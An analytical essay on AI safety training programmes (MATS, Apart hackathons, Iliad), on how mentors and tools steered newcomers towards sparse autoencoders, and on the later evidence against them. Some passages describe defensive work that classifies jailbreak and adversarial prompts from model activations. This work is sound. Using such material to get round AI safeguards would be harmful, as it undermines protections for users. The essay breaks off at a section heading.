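In its call for the next round, Dovetail warned that its questions seem to take longer than ten weeks to produce results, and it offered some people a year-long stay. That cohort presented more concrete work. In the talk Dovetail listed first, Santiago Cifuentes extended a theorem that capable agents must contain a model of their world. His version also covers agents that behave partly at random and cannot observe everything around them. A normal ten-week MATS programme would therefore suit this kind of work badly unless most theory fellows got an extension.

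The largest recent effort is by Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, which also runs a conference series and is setting up a journal. Iliad's *Announcing* opened applications for a month-long course and a three-month fellowship in 2026, which grew out of a pilot with PIBBSS. The course covers interpretability as well as agent foundations and learning theory, so participants see several directions before they commit to one. Iliad (2026) then added three more cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because of the number and quality of applicants. The demand suggests that many mathematically trained newcomers will choose less popular work if someone funds it. It is too early to judge the quality of their research, as two of the new cohorts run until February and March 2027.

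#### Comparing the results

Mainstream programmes look far more productive, though they also have more money and better-known mentors. MATS reports that by early 2026 its 446 alumni had co-written more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. More than 65% of the 200-plus people in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025 have published work from it. Citation counts also favour popular subjects, because small fields have few researchers to cite each paper.

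People in a programme with varied projects can still publish. Projects at the tenth AI Safety Camp, held from January to April 2025, ranged from technical research to expanding the campaign group PauseAI. AI Safety Camp reports that its projects led to published papers, grants for further research and full-time jobs, though it has no comparison group of narrower projects.

Small programmes will often fail to produce a breakthrough even when a funder was right to support them. In the worked example, the best division puts seven of the 20 projects on method B, yet together those seven have only a 10% chance of producing even one success. Funders therefore need an earlier sign of progress when deciding whether to continue. For a theory programme, that sign could be researchers outside it using its definitions or building on its proofs within a year or two.

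## Whether mentors, applicants or tools choose the method

If mentors choose the topics, many similar projects do not mean that newcomers are copying each other, and a programme can change what newcomers work on by choosing different mentors. But newcomers may already want to use a particular method when they apply. They may also pick whatever method they can get running in the time they have.

### How much mentors decide

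MATS accepts mentors first, and the mentors then select fellows. In winter 2023-24, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. Some of their tests were hard to pass without already knowing the subject. David Dalrymple, for example, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a "stochastic hybrid system", a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance.

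Once the fellows arrived, most mentors helped shape the projects without dictating them. Others assigned topics or offered a list to choose from.

Neel Nanda's stream that winter shows how much a mentor can influence a project without assigning it:

1. Applicants spent about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability.
2. Nanda accepted 30 of them for online training. For three weeks they watched him do research, heard lectures on the field's main techniques and on SAEs, and read papers such as *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs. They also discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all.
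3. They spent the next two weeks on a research project in pairs.
4. Nanda chose ten people, mostly on the strength of these projects, and the pairs continued the same work in Berkeley.

Even if the pairs picked their own projects, they did so after three weeks of hearing what Nanda found interesting, and they knew he would decide who could stay.

Without these ten fellows, interpretability would have had about 18 of 53 fellows, or 34% instead of 44%, and would still have been the largest field. MATS planned a share of 35% for the following summer, so one large stream changed interpretability's share by about as much as the whole planned rebalancing.

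Nanda may also have influenced many people outside his stream. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another MATS mentor that winter, attributes much of the excitement about SAEs to Nanda's charisma and the number of enthusiastic young people Nanda was mentoring. He also mentions Golden Gate Claude. He thinks the turning point came when Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was disappointed with SAEs and would work on probes instead. If he is right, Nanda played a large part in making SAEs popular and later in making them less so.

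This is one person's impression, and Garriga-Alonso writes that he did not follow the hype at its peak in 2024. The list of MATS papers fits his account, since Nanda and two other mentors between them co-wrote most of the SAE papers from summer 2024. But the list would look much the same if newcomers had become excited about SAEs on their own and then applied to the mentors who worked on them.

### What happened when Nanda changed his mind

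A better test is what newcomers do when a mentor loses interest in a method. In February 2025, Nanda invited applications for his summer stream and published a list of research ideas. He wrote that he had mostly been interested in SAE projects in previous rounds, but was now less excited about them and thought they were "unlikely to be a silver bullet". SAEs were one of six areas on the list:

- **Reasoning models.** Applicants could edit a step in a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changed, or keep the first few lines and have the model write the rest again.
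- **SAEs.** Nanda preferred projects that measured or tried to fix their problems. He suspected, for instance, that researchers' labels for dictionary items were often much too general.
- **Model diffing.** This means comparing a model before and after further training to find out what the training changed.
- **Complex or safety-relevant behaviour.** One idea was to study what models infer about a user's age, gender or education.
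- **Useful tasks.** Projects would try to beat methods from outside interpretability on a practical problem, and a simple probe was as welcome as an SAE.
- **Basic assumptions.** One question was whether superposition really occurs in language models.

Applicants could still propose SAE projects, and SAEs or crosscoders appeared under several other headings. The main change in the list was what Nanda wanted people to use them for.

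There seems to be no published breakdown of his stream's projects by method, so it is hard to say how much they changed. By September 2025, none of the seven starter projects in his guide for newcomers was about SAEs, and some projects in his stream dealt with written reasoning. But the change had started before the list appeared. The paper on models that answer "yes" to two contradictory questions came from the cohort that began in January 2025.

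DeepSeek R1 came out the same month. Nanda put reasoning models first on his list partly because small versions of R1 had made them practical to study. A new tool therefore changed the mentor's interests, and he passed the change on to applicants. Both influenced the choice, though other researchers would probably have started studying reasoning models without Nanda's list.

### What applicants want

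Interpretability was the most popular field among the 1,331 people who applied to be MATS fellows in summer 2024 or winter 2024-25. It was also the most popular among the 54 potential mentors who had applied by then. Even so, MATS cut the share of its fellows in interpretability by about half between winter 2023-24 and winter 2024-25.

MATS could do this because it had far more applicants than places. In winter 2023-24, 429 people applied and 63 got in. If every field has enough good applicants, the programme decides how many people work in each one, and applicants' preferences affect how hard each is to get into. If 200 people apply for ten places in interpretability and 50 apply for ten places in control, each field still ends up with ten fellows.

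The most detailed figures on demand are in the unsigned analysis of MATS selection data for summer 2026. At the last stage, applicants chose which streams to apply to, and each stream ranked the people it wanted:

| Group | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 (8.6%) |
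| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 (9.4%) |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 71 | 4 (2.8%) |
| Other | 1 | 178 | 178 | 4 (2.2%) |

Evaluations had the most applicants in total. Interpretability had the most per stream of the three large groups, but this does not show that it was the most popular, because the analysis counts each person once per group, however many of its streams they applied to. If the same 600 people applied to every stream in a group, doubling the streams from 8 to 16 would halve the ratio from 75 to about 38 without any change in demand. This may be why the group with only one stream has the highest ratio.

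People could also apply to several groups. The three large groups add up to 1,930, but only about 2,200 people applied to MATS, and many of them did not reach this stage, so many applicants must appear in two or three rows. Someone who applied for interpretability, evaluations and control showed little preference among them. The table also leaves out Nanda's stream, and including it could raise the interpretability figure considerably.

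The table shows that no large group was short of applicants. Each of the three ranked about five people per stream, although applicants per stream ranged from 48 to 76. MATS could probably have moved some places from one group to another and still filled them, if it had found the mentors.

#### When mentors are scarce

MATS had difficulty recruiting governance mentors. In a comment on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested in mentoring. It tried again for winter 2023-24, with little success. For the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 programmes, it contacted 25, of whom seven were interested. Kidd said the supply of mentors limited any larger move towards governance. He suspected that some researchers did not want to be associated with MATS's community, and that other fellowships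 were already making good use of the people available.

One of these was ERA, which planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance that year. If MATS had hired ERA's mentors, its own cohort would have become more varied, but the field as a whole might not have changed.

#### How earlier choices carry over

Applicants have more influence before they reach a fellowship, when they choose what to study and a first project. MATS's scoring for summer 2026 rewarded those who then stayed in the same area. Research skills made up half of an applicant's overall score for empirical work. MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

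Suppose an applicant has done a good SAE project and gets 80 out of 100 for research skills. That score adds 40 points to their overall score if they apply to closely related streams, but only 24 if they apply to distant ones. They might be just as interested in control, but they have a better chance of getting in if they stay with interpretability. The rule makes sense for a mentor who needs someone productive within ten weeks, but it also means an early choice of method can affect what a newcomer does a year later.

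Something similar may happen when fellows look for jobs. MATS asked the winter 2023-24 fellows which organisations they wanted at a career fair, and the 23 who answered were most interested in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd thought this was partly because these companies had leading teams in the fellows' fields. He also said fellows' wish to continue their research might be "overdetermined", since they had passed a very selective process to work on exactly that subject. Nanda, who also commented on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, had found that fellows often, but not always, stay in the same field.

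A critic in the same discussion thought the influence went both ways, because some people chose a subject in order to work at one of these companies. The critic also pointed out that MATS selects both mentors and fellows, so the interests of both groups partly reflect its decisions. If this is right, even a survey of fellows' preferences would not show what newcomers wanted before the programme selected them.

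### Tools and themes at hackathons

Tools probably matter most at hackathons, where participants have a weekend to produce a result. Apart Research advises other organisers to prepare starter code so complete that participants can get a presentable project by copying it and typing two commands. They can then turn it into original work with small changes. This is good advice for beginners with so little time, but it gives whoever writes the starter code a lot of influence over which method participants use.

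#### An event built around SAEs

From 22 to 25 November 2024, Apart ran a hackathon called "Reprogramming AI Models", where participants used software from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The organisers had largely chosen the subject before anyone signed up. At the Swiss university EPFL, *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon@EPFL* invited people to "decode a black box model" with mechanistic interpretability and offered free access to models. In Groningen, AISIG's *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon* suggested studying features, building tools to find them, or making dashboards to display them. It listed Nanda as one of the experts and offered up to $2,000 in prizes.

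The software also favoured sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from two months earlier, describes an SAE the company had trained on layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Users could see which dictionary items, which Goodfire calls features, had contributed to an answer and make them stronger or weaker. These items were also the main interface of the service Goodfire launched shortly after the hackathon.

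In *Reprogramming AI Models Hackathon* (2024), a participant describes how one team tested whether a model's activations could reveal prompts designed to make it misbehave. The team used Goodfire's software to measure how strongly each SAE feature responded to a prompt, then trained simple classifiers on these measurements. The classifiers could tell adversarial prompts from safe ones, and successful attacks from failed ones. The team stressed that they had done all the work in two days and that the results needed more testing.

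The team could have investigated the same question with a linear probe on the raw activations, which would also have been a useful comparison. Goodfire's tool made SAE features the obvious choice. At launch, Goodfire presented two similar uses of it: detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards and classifying text using SAE features. This overlap suggests that the tool encouraged certain projects, though the team may have thought of theirs independently.

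There seems to be no published count of the entries or of how many used SAEs. A team could have built a dashboard without studying SAEs themselves, but the dashboard would still have displayed SAE output.

Apart Research's earlier event, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, which Nanda co-hosted, had a broad interpretability theme and received 25 entries. These included projects on individual neurons, the risks of editing a model's knowledge, and backup components that take over when others fail. Another team probed what a model had learned about solved games. The theme determined the field but left room for several methods. However, comparing the two events exaggerates the effect of Goodfire's tool, because SAEs were not yet popular at the time of the earlier one.

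#### An event with broad themes

Apart's Global South hackathon in June 2026 was much more open. Teams at 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific could work on AI security, technical safety, responsible AI or governance. They submitted 216 reports, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*.

AI Safety México counted 65 participants and 19 projects from its two sites and online team members. The subjects included attacks on AI agents, deepfakes, legal errors, government policy, and whether models behave less safely in Mexican regional Spanish. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects it names was about interpretability. But one of the six winners across all sites was "Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences", so at least one team seems to have studied a model's internal representations.

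Even here, the organisers influenced what people worked on. The Mexican team first looked at the country's existing AI safety research and found mostly security and governance. It then agreed on the four tracks with other Latin American organisers. In Bogotá, the main organiser proposed a track on autonomous weapons and invited a former UN arms investigator to speak.

The two events also took place a year and a half apart, when different subjects were popular, and most of the Mexican participants were completely new to AI safety. Their projects show that newcomers with a wide choice do not all pick interpretability, but not what the 2024 participants would have done with the same choice.

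#### Who pays for the theme, and who stays

Organisations can pay Apart Research to run hackathons and fellowships on subjects they care about. Apart's examples include testing Goodfire's tools and creating hundreds of tasks for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Apart estimates that $12,500 pays for a hackathon with at least 300 people, or about $40 each. A sponsor can therefore influence what hundreds of newcomers try for a weekend at a small fraction of the cost of a few fellowship places.

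The direct effect on what participants do later may be small. By November 2025, Apart had had more than 5,000 hackathon participants but only 105 fellows, or about 2%. Those fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. Apart does not break these numbers down by theme, so they don't show whether people from the Goodfire event were more likely to continue with SAEs.

A student event in Georgia had more follow-up. Georgia Tech's AI safety group set model evaluations as the theme of its track at the university's largest AI hackathon, according to Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective*. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that about half of those who submitted a project then joined the group's introductory programme or became active members. Many newcomers were evidently happy to continue after a first project on a theme someone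 else had chosen, though this figure doesn't show whether they continued with evaluations.

### How much each explains

MATS's decisions about mentors and places probably explain most of the change in how many of its fellows work in each field. Interpretability's share fell by about half in a year, even though it was still the most popular choice. Those decisions explain much less within interpretability, because SAEs made up about the same proportion of the papers before and after the rebalancing. Individual mentors and new tools seem to have mattered more there, and applicants' own enthusiasm may have mattered just as much. At hackathons, the organiser's theme and software can narrow the choice before newcomers arrive.

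MATS could learn more by checking whether fellows in the same stream use the same method. Suppose 30 interpretability fellows work in ten streams of three, and half of them use SAEs. If mentors choose the method, all three fellows in each stream will use SAEs or none will. If fellows choose independently, that will be true of only about a quarter of the streams, or two or three of the ten.

A high number would not prove that mentors decide, because people who like SAEs may apply to the same mentor and then share code. MATS would also need to know what the fellows wanted to do before they arrived. Nanda's applicants submit a small research project, so he could compare the methods used in applications from before and after his February 2025 list. If SAE use fell faster among his applicants than among applicants to other interpretability mentors, the list probably had an effect beyond the general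 change in fashion. He could then check how many accepted applicants switched methods after they joined.

Hackathon organisers could test the effect of tools more directly by giving a random half of the teams starter code for SAEs and the other half equally good code for linear probes, while letting every team use either method. If most teams kept the method they were given, the starter code would explain more of their choices than their prior preferences would.

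## What the sparse autoencoder projects produced

Even if newcomers chose SAEs largely because of their mentors and tools, the twentieth project could still have been worthwhile if it added something to the first 19. The projects mainly developed new SAE variants, found faults in SAEs, created shared tests and compared SAEs with simpler methods. Most of the papers also have an experienced researcher as a co-author, so newcomers share the credit.

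### BatchTopK, a new variant

A later design called the TopK SAE replaces the sparsity penalty by keeping the *k* strongest items for each token and setting the rest to zero. Two MATS fellows, Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, thought a fixed number was too rigid, because some tokens carry more information than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), they and their mentor, Neel Nanda, pooled the items from a batch of *n* tokens and kept the *n* × *k* strongest.

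Suppose *k* is 2 and a batch has two tokens. The items have strengths of 5, 4 and 3 on the first token and 1, 0.5 and 0.2 on the second. TopK keeps the two strongest items for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four strongest across the batch (5, 4, 3 and 1), so the first token gets three items and the second gets one.

BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models the fellows tried, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Results against JumpReLU, a leading design that learns a separate threshold for each item, were mixed. On Gemma, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately, but its reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU's only at the lowest setting, 16 active items per token. The fellows did not test whether people could interpret the items more easily. BatchTopK was a small technical improvement, and its value depended on whether better reconstruction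 made SAEs more useful.

### Feature absorption and a partial remedy

In *A is for Absorption* (September 2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues at LASR Labs found a more basic problem. An SAE item can seem to represent a concept yet stay inactive on some obvious examples of it.

The cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), so its activations for "short" are (1, 1). An SAE with one item for each concept needs both items at strength 1, so the penalty is 2α. But if the item for "short" points in the combined direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reproduce the activations alone at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41α. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the item for "short" has absorbed "starts with S". The item for "starts with S" still responds to other words that start with S, but not to "short".

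The team first produced absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they appeared independently, but absorption occurred when one feature appeared only together with another.

They then looked for it in real models, using the first letters of words as a test. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. When the team removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

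Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. This matters for safety because an item for deception might miss the kinds of deception that have their own items.

Three months later, Bussmann and Leask had a partial remedy, again with Nanda. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, trained five nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. Leaving out a small extra term, the loss is:

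L = ‖z − ẑ₁‖² + ‖z − ẑ₂‖² + … + ‖z − ẑ₅‖²

The first copy, ẑ₁, can use only the first 2,304 items, and the last, ẑ₅, can use all 36,864. The early items must therefore reconstruct the activations without the later ones. If "starts with S" is an early item and "short" a late one, ẑ₁ gets worse when the early item fails to activate on "short".

On the first-letter test, the absorption rate was about 0.03, compared with about 0.29 for the larger BatchTopK SAEs, but reconstruction was somewhat worse. The LASR team had described a specific fault and a way to measure it, and the MATS fellows used both. This is good evidence in favour of concentration, because people working on the same method at different programmes could build on each other's results within months.

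### SAEBench, a shared test

By late 2024 there were many kinds of SAE and no agreed way to compare them. SAEBench, which grew out of the summer 2024 MATS cohort, was meant to provide one. MATS lists three of SAEBench's 15 authors as alumni: Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and David Chanin. Staff at Decode Research helped build the infrastructure, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Nanda supervised the project.

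The eight measures are:

- **Loss recovered:** how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces its activations.
- **Automated interpretability:** how well a language model can predict which texts activate an item from a short description of it.
- **Sparse probing:** how well a classifier detects a concept using only a few items.
- **Absorption:** how often other items take over part of a concept, as in the LASR project.
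- **RAVEL:** whether researchers can change one fact without changing related ones, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with French.
- **Unlearning:** whether forcing items to a negative strength whenever they become active removes hazardous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether removing a few items stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender.
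- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether removing the items for one category affects only the classifier for that category.

Fellows had worked on several of these before. For example, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues had introduced TPP in an earlier MATS paper.

Most importantly, Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, the goal of much earlier work, did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Newcomers who had spent months on slightly better reconstruction had therefore been improving a measure that was a poor guide to usefulness.

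#### A later audit

The tests themselves had problems. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of the measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, counting two versions of sparse probing separately, and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. With 500 items removed, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, so by these measures an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

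TPP was also very noisy. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with 50 items removed, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.083, almost as much as the average score, before he would trust the difference.

Matryoshka SAEs had done best on five measures, including SCR and TPP, so the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs now comes mostly from the other three: RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure. The most reliable measure was a newer version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five, though even this was poor at distinguishing small changes to the same design. It came from a project testing whether SAEs were useful at all.

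### Comparisons with simple baselines

In that project, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether a classifier does better with an SAE's features than with a model's raw activations. The two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of MIT, did the work in Nanda's MATS stream. Engels had already published on how language models represent concepts, so he was not completely new to the field.

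They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and went as follows:

1. Run each text through the model and record the activations on the last token.
2. Pass these activations through an SAE and find the 16 or 128 items whose average strength differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples.
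3. Train a linear classifier on those items.
4. Train five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe.
5. For each dataset, choose the classifier that does best on validation data and test it on new examples. Do this once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without them.

The last step measures how much an SAE adds to the simpler tools. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average result was slightly worse than without SAEs.

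The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a few meaningful items might be a better basis for a classifier than thousands of raw numbers. They tested classifiers with as few as two training examples, with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, and with incorrect labels. For eight datasets they also changed the test texts, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

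Several promising results shrank or disappeared when the researchers improved the baseline. For example, letting the SAE classifier use every token instead of only the last raised its share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once a baseline could also use every token. One SAE feature seemed to reveal ungrammatical sentences that a dataset labelled as grammatical, but logistic regression could find them too. A newcomer who stopped at the first comparison might have published each result as a success for SAEs.

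### Google DeepMind's reassessment

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including those that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, some with jailbreaks not used in training.

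A linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used the best single SAE feature did much worse and could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, the SAE classifier did well on familiar prompts but worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research and planned other work, such as comparing models before and after training. It kept SAEs as a tool and thought they still had some uses, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

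Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this test is limited because a model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept. In that case, a linear probe can combine many concepts to match the researchers' labels, while an SAE that correctly found the model's own concepts would still do worse. The result is therefore stronger evidence that SAEs are a poor way to build this kind of detector than that they fail to explain models.

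### Did newcomers bring the reassessment forward?

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result would not have been enough to make them change direction. They also relied on negative results from elsewhere and on known faults such as absorption. The main evidence arrived over about six months:

| Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Absorption in every SAE tested; no SAE matched a linear probe at detecting first letters | LASR Labs |
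| October 2024 | SAEs did worse than a simpler method at removing hazardous biology knowledge | MATS |
| Early 2025 | Simple methods beat SAEs at detecting concepts and adding them to a model's answers | Other researchers |
| February 2025 | SAEs gave no consistent advantage across 113 datasets | MATS |
| March 2025 | SAEs did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar harmful prompts | Google DeepMind |

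On one reading, newcomers made the reassessment happen sooner. Two of the three outside studies that the DeepMind team cited for negative results came from MATS, and the absorption result came from LASR Labs. Without this work, the team would have had only its own disappointing result and one from outside. The fellows also published results that made their own method look worse.

But the fellows' work was closely connected to DeepMind's. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the February paper and the March post, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the biology paper and the March post. This overlap probably helped the results reach the team quickly. It also makes it hard to tell whether the fellows changed their mentors' minds or ran tests their mentors already wanted.

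On the other reading, a few good comparisons in early 2024 would have been enough. Linear probes were nearly a decade old, and the first SAE papers on language models had appeared in autumn 2023. Yet in February 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had found SAEs unhelpful on a practical task, both from autumn 2024. In a small project, training and comparing a probe takes a few hours. Doing this well on 113 datasets would take much longer, but the idea did not depend on any 2024 discovery.

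A good objection to this is that an earlier study would have had to rely on smaller collections of SAEs with older designs, so SAE researchers could reasonably have answered that better SAEs would do better. Both the February and March studies used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released only in July 2024. Kantamneni and Engels later tested whether newer designs were better at probing and found hardly any improvement, none of it statistically significant. Older SAEs would therefore probably have given a similar answer, but nobody could have known that in early 2024.

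The second reading seems more convincing for the comparisons with baselines. Most of the reassessment came from four or five studies, while MATS alone listed 17 papers about SAEs from summer 2023 to winter 2024-25. If two or three fellows in winter 2023-24 had compared SAEs with linear probes, later cohorts might have spent less time on small design changes. Such results might not have persuaded everyone, but they would have given newcomers a reason to expect more from SAE work than better reconstruction.

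The first reading is more convincing for absorption. A comparison with a probe can show that an SAE latent misses examples, but not why. The LASR team had to trace individual words through the SAE to find the cause, and that explanation led directly to an improvement.

### How much of the work was duplicated

At least two SAE ideas, including BatchTopK, occurred to different people at about the same time. In November 2024, Kola Ayonrinde, also at MATS, described the "Mutual Choice" SAE in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. It likewise keeps the strongest items across all tokens in a batch, and Ayonrinde called BatchTopK "closely analogous" to it.

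The overlap was only partial, because Ayonrinde's paper also introduced the "Feature Choice" SAE, which limits how many tokens each feature can respond to. It makes every feature active in every batch, so none is wasted. Still, both ideas came from the same programme, and the researchers might have divided the work if they had known about each other's projects early enough.

The second case was the Matryoshka SAE. Noa Nabeshima published the same idea under the same name a week before Bussmann, Leask and Nanda. They had worked independently and described the coincidence as a natural replication. They then combined their work in a conference paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which tested dictionaries of fixed and randomly chosen sizes. Here the duplication made the result more reliable, though one team could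 probably have repeated the other's experiment in less time than it took both to develop the method.

The SAEBench paper names ten modified designs from ten papers, which allow a very rough estimate of duplication. MATS fellows wrote at least four of the papers: Switch, BatchTopK, Feature Choice and Matryoshka. Three of those four, all but Switch, contain an idea that someone else developed at about the same time.

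This sample shows that duplication happened among prominent projects, but it is far too small to estimate how common duplication was among newcomer projects in general. It includes only designs well known enough for the SAEBench team to mention, and it counts only overlaps that the researchers noticed and reported. Nobody seems to have compared the methods in the hundreds of forum posts, hackathon reports and unfinished projects.

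Projects can also add little without duplicating each other. The ten modifications to the SAE were all different, but most aimed at better reconstruction, which turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues could find only two negative results on practical tasks. Both lists are incomplete, but the contrast suggests that another project in 2024 could still have added a lot by comparing SAEs with a simple alternative, and would probably have added much less by making another small change to the design.

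### Where SAEs stand in 2026

Some evidence from 2026 is even less favourable to SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from known features. They created 3,200 random directions, or features, in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. Each SAE had 3,200 dictionary items, so it could in principle find every feature.

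The results depended heavily on the design:

| Design | All features equally common | Some features much more common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% recovered |

In the second, more realistic setting, the reconstructions from all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but the designs recovered mainly the most common features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active items left less room for other solutions. Bussmann and Leask had relaxed this limit to improve reconstruction.

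Real models may not represent concepts as random directions that appear independently of each other, so the percentages may not apply to them. The same researchers also trained SAEs on real models while keeping parts of each SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

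Peng, Movva and colleagues are more optimistic in *Position* (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They distinguish tasks where researchers already know the concept from tasks where they want to discover it. Detecting harmful intent is the first kind of task, because the researcher can collect examples and train a probe. A probe is less useful for finding out what makes people click on headlines, because it needs a concept to look for. An SAE can list many candidate concepts, such as protests or surprise, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks.

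This distinction fits most of the evidence from 2025. SAEs failed most clearly at detecting, adding or removing known concepts, while the DeepMind team found them helpful for noticing unexpected patterns in its own data. The distinction is not absolute, since logistic regression also helped to uncover some problems with datasets.

The tests with partly random SAEs matter more for explaining a language model than for studying a dataset. Someone studying headlines can check a candidate concept on new headlines, so it makes little difference whether the model uses it. Explaining the model requires knowing that the model uses the concept, which a plausible list of items does not show.

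Some of the newcomers' work has remained in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) cites the absorption study. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) includes BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as comparisons. In its tests with dictionaries of 16,000 items, both designs had an accuracy of about 0.77 when a classifier could use only one item. All three papers are about SAEs or the features they are supposed to find, so they show that the work has had lasting influence within this line of research, but not that it is useful outside it.

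## What happens to people when the method loses favour

Some of the SAE papers from 2024 are still in use, but the newcomers who wrote them also needed jobs. Choosing a fashionable method can be a correlated career bet, because its success depends on the same event as many other people's choices. If employers lose interest in SAEs, everyone who specialised in them has to look for something else at the same time.

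### What linked careers do to a cohort

Suppose a cohort has 60 fellows, and each has a 50% chance of a lasting career in alignment. On average 30 of them will succeed, whether or not their careers depend on the same event. What changes is how far a typical cohort ends up from this average. The standard deviation of the share who succeed is:

SD = √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

Here *p* is each fellow's chance of success, *n* is the number of fellows, and ρ is the correlation between any two fellows' outcomes. The standard deviation is about 6 percentage points if outcomes are independent (ρ = 0) and about 36 if the correlation is 0.5.

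Suppose a method has an even chance of staying in favour, and each fellow working on it has about an 85% chance of a lasting career if it does and about a 15% chance if it doesn't. Each fellow's overall chance is 50%, but the correlation between any two fellows' outcomes is about 0.5. A cohort of 60 will therefore probably have about 51 successes or about 9, and hardly ever 30.

The decline of SAEs probably had a much weaker effect. If a method's decline cuts each fellow's chance only from 60% to 40%, the correlation is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 12 points. Also, at most about a third of MATS's summer 2024 projects seem to have involved SAEs. If 20 of the 60 fellows have outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 and the other 40 are independent, the standard deviation is 13 points. In both cases, results vary about twice as much as they would if all the fellows' outcomes were independent.

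In this model, newcomers who care only about their own chances have no reason to avoid a crowded method. A programme might have a reason, because the field needs a steady supply of people who can become mentors, and a cohort with nine successes leaves a gap in that supply.

#### When fellows compete for the same jobs

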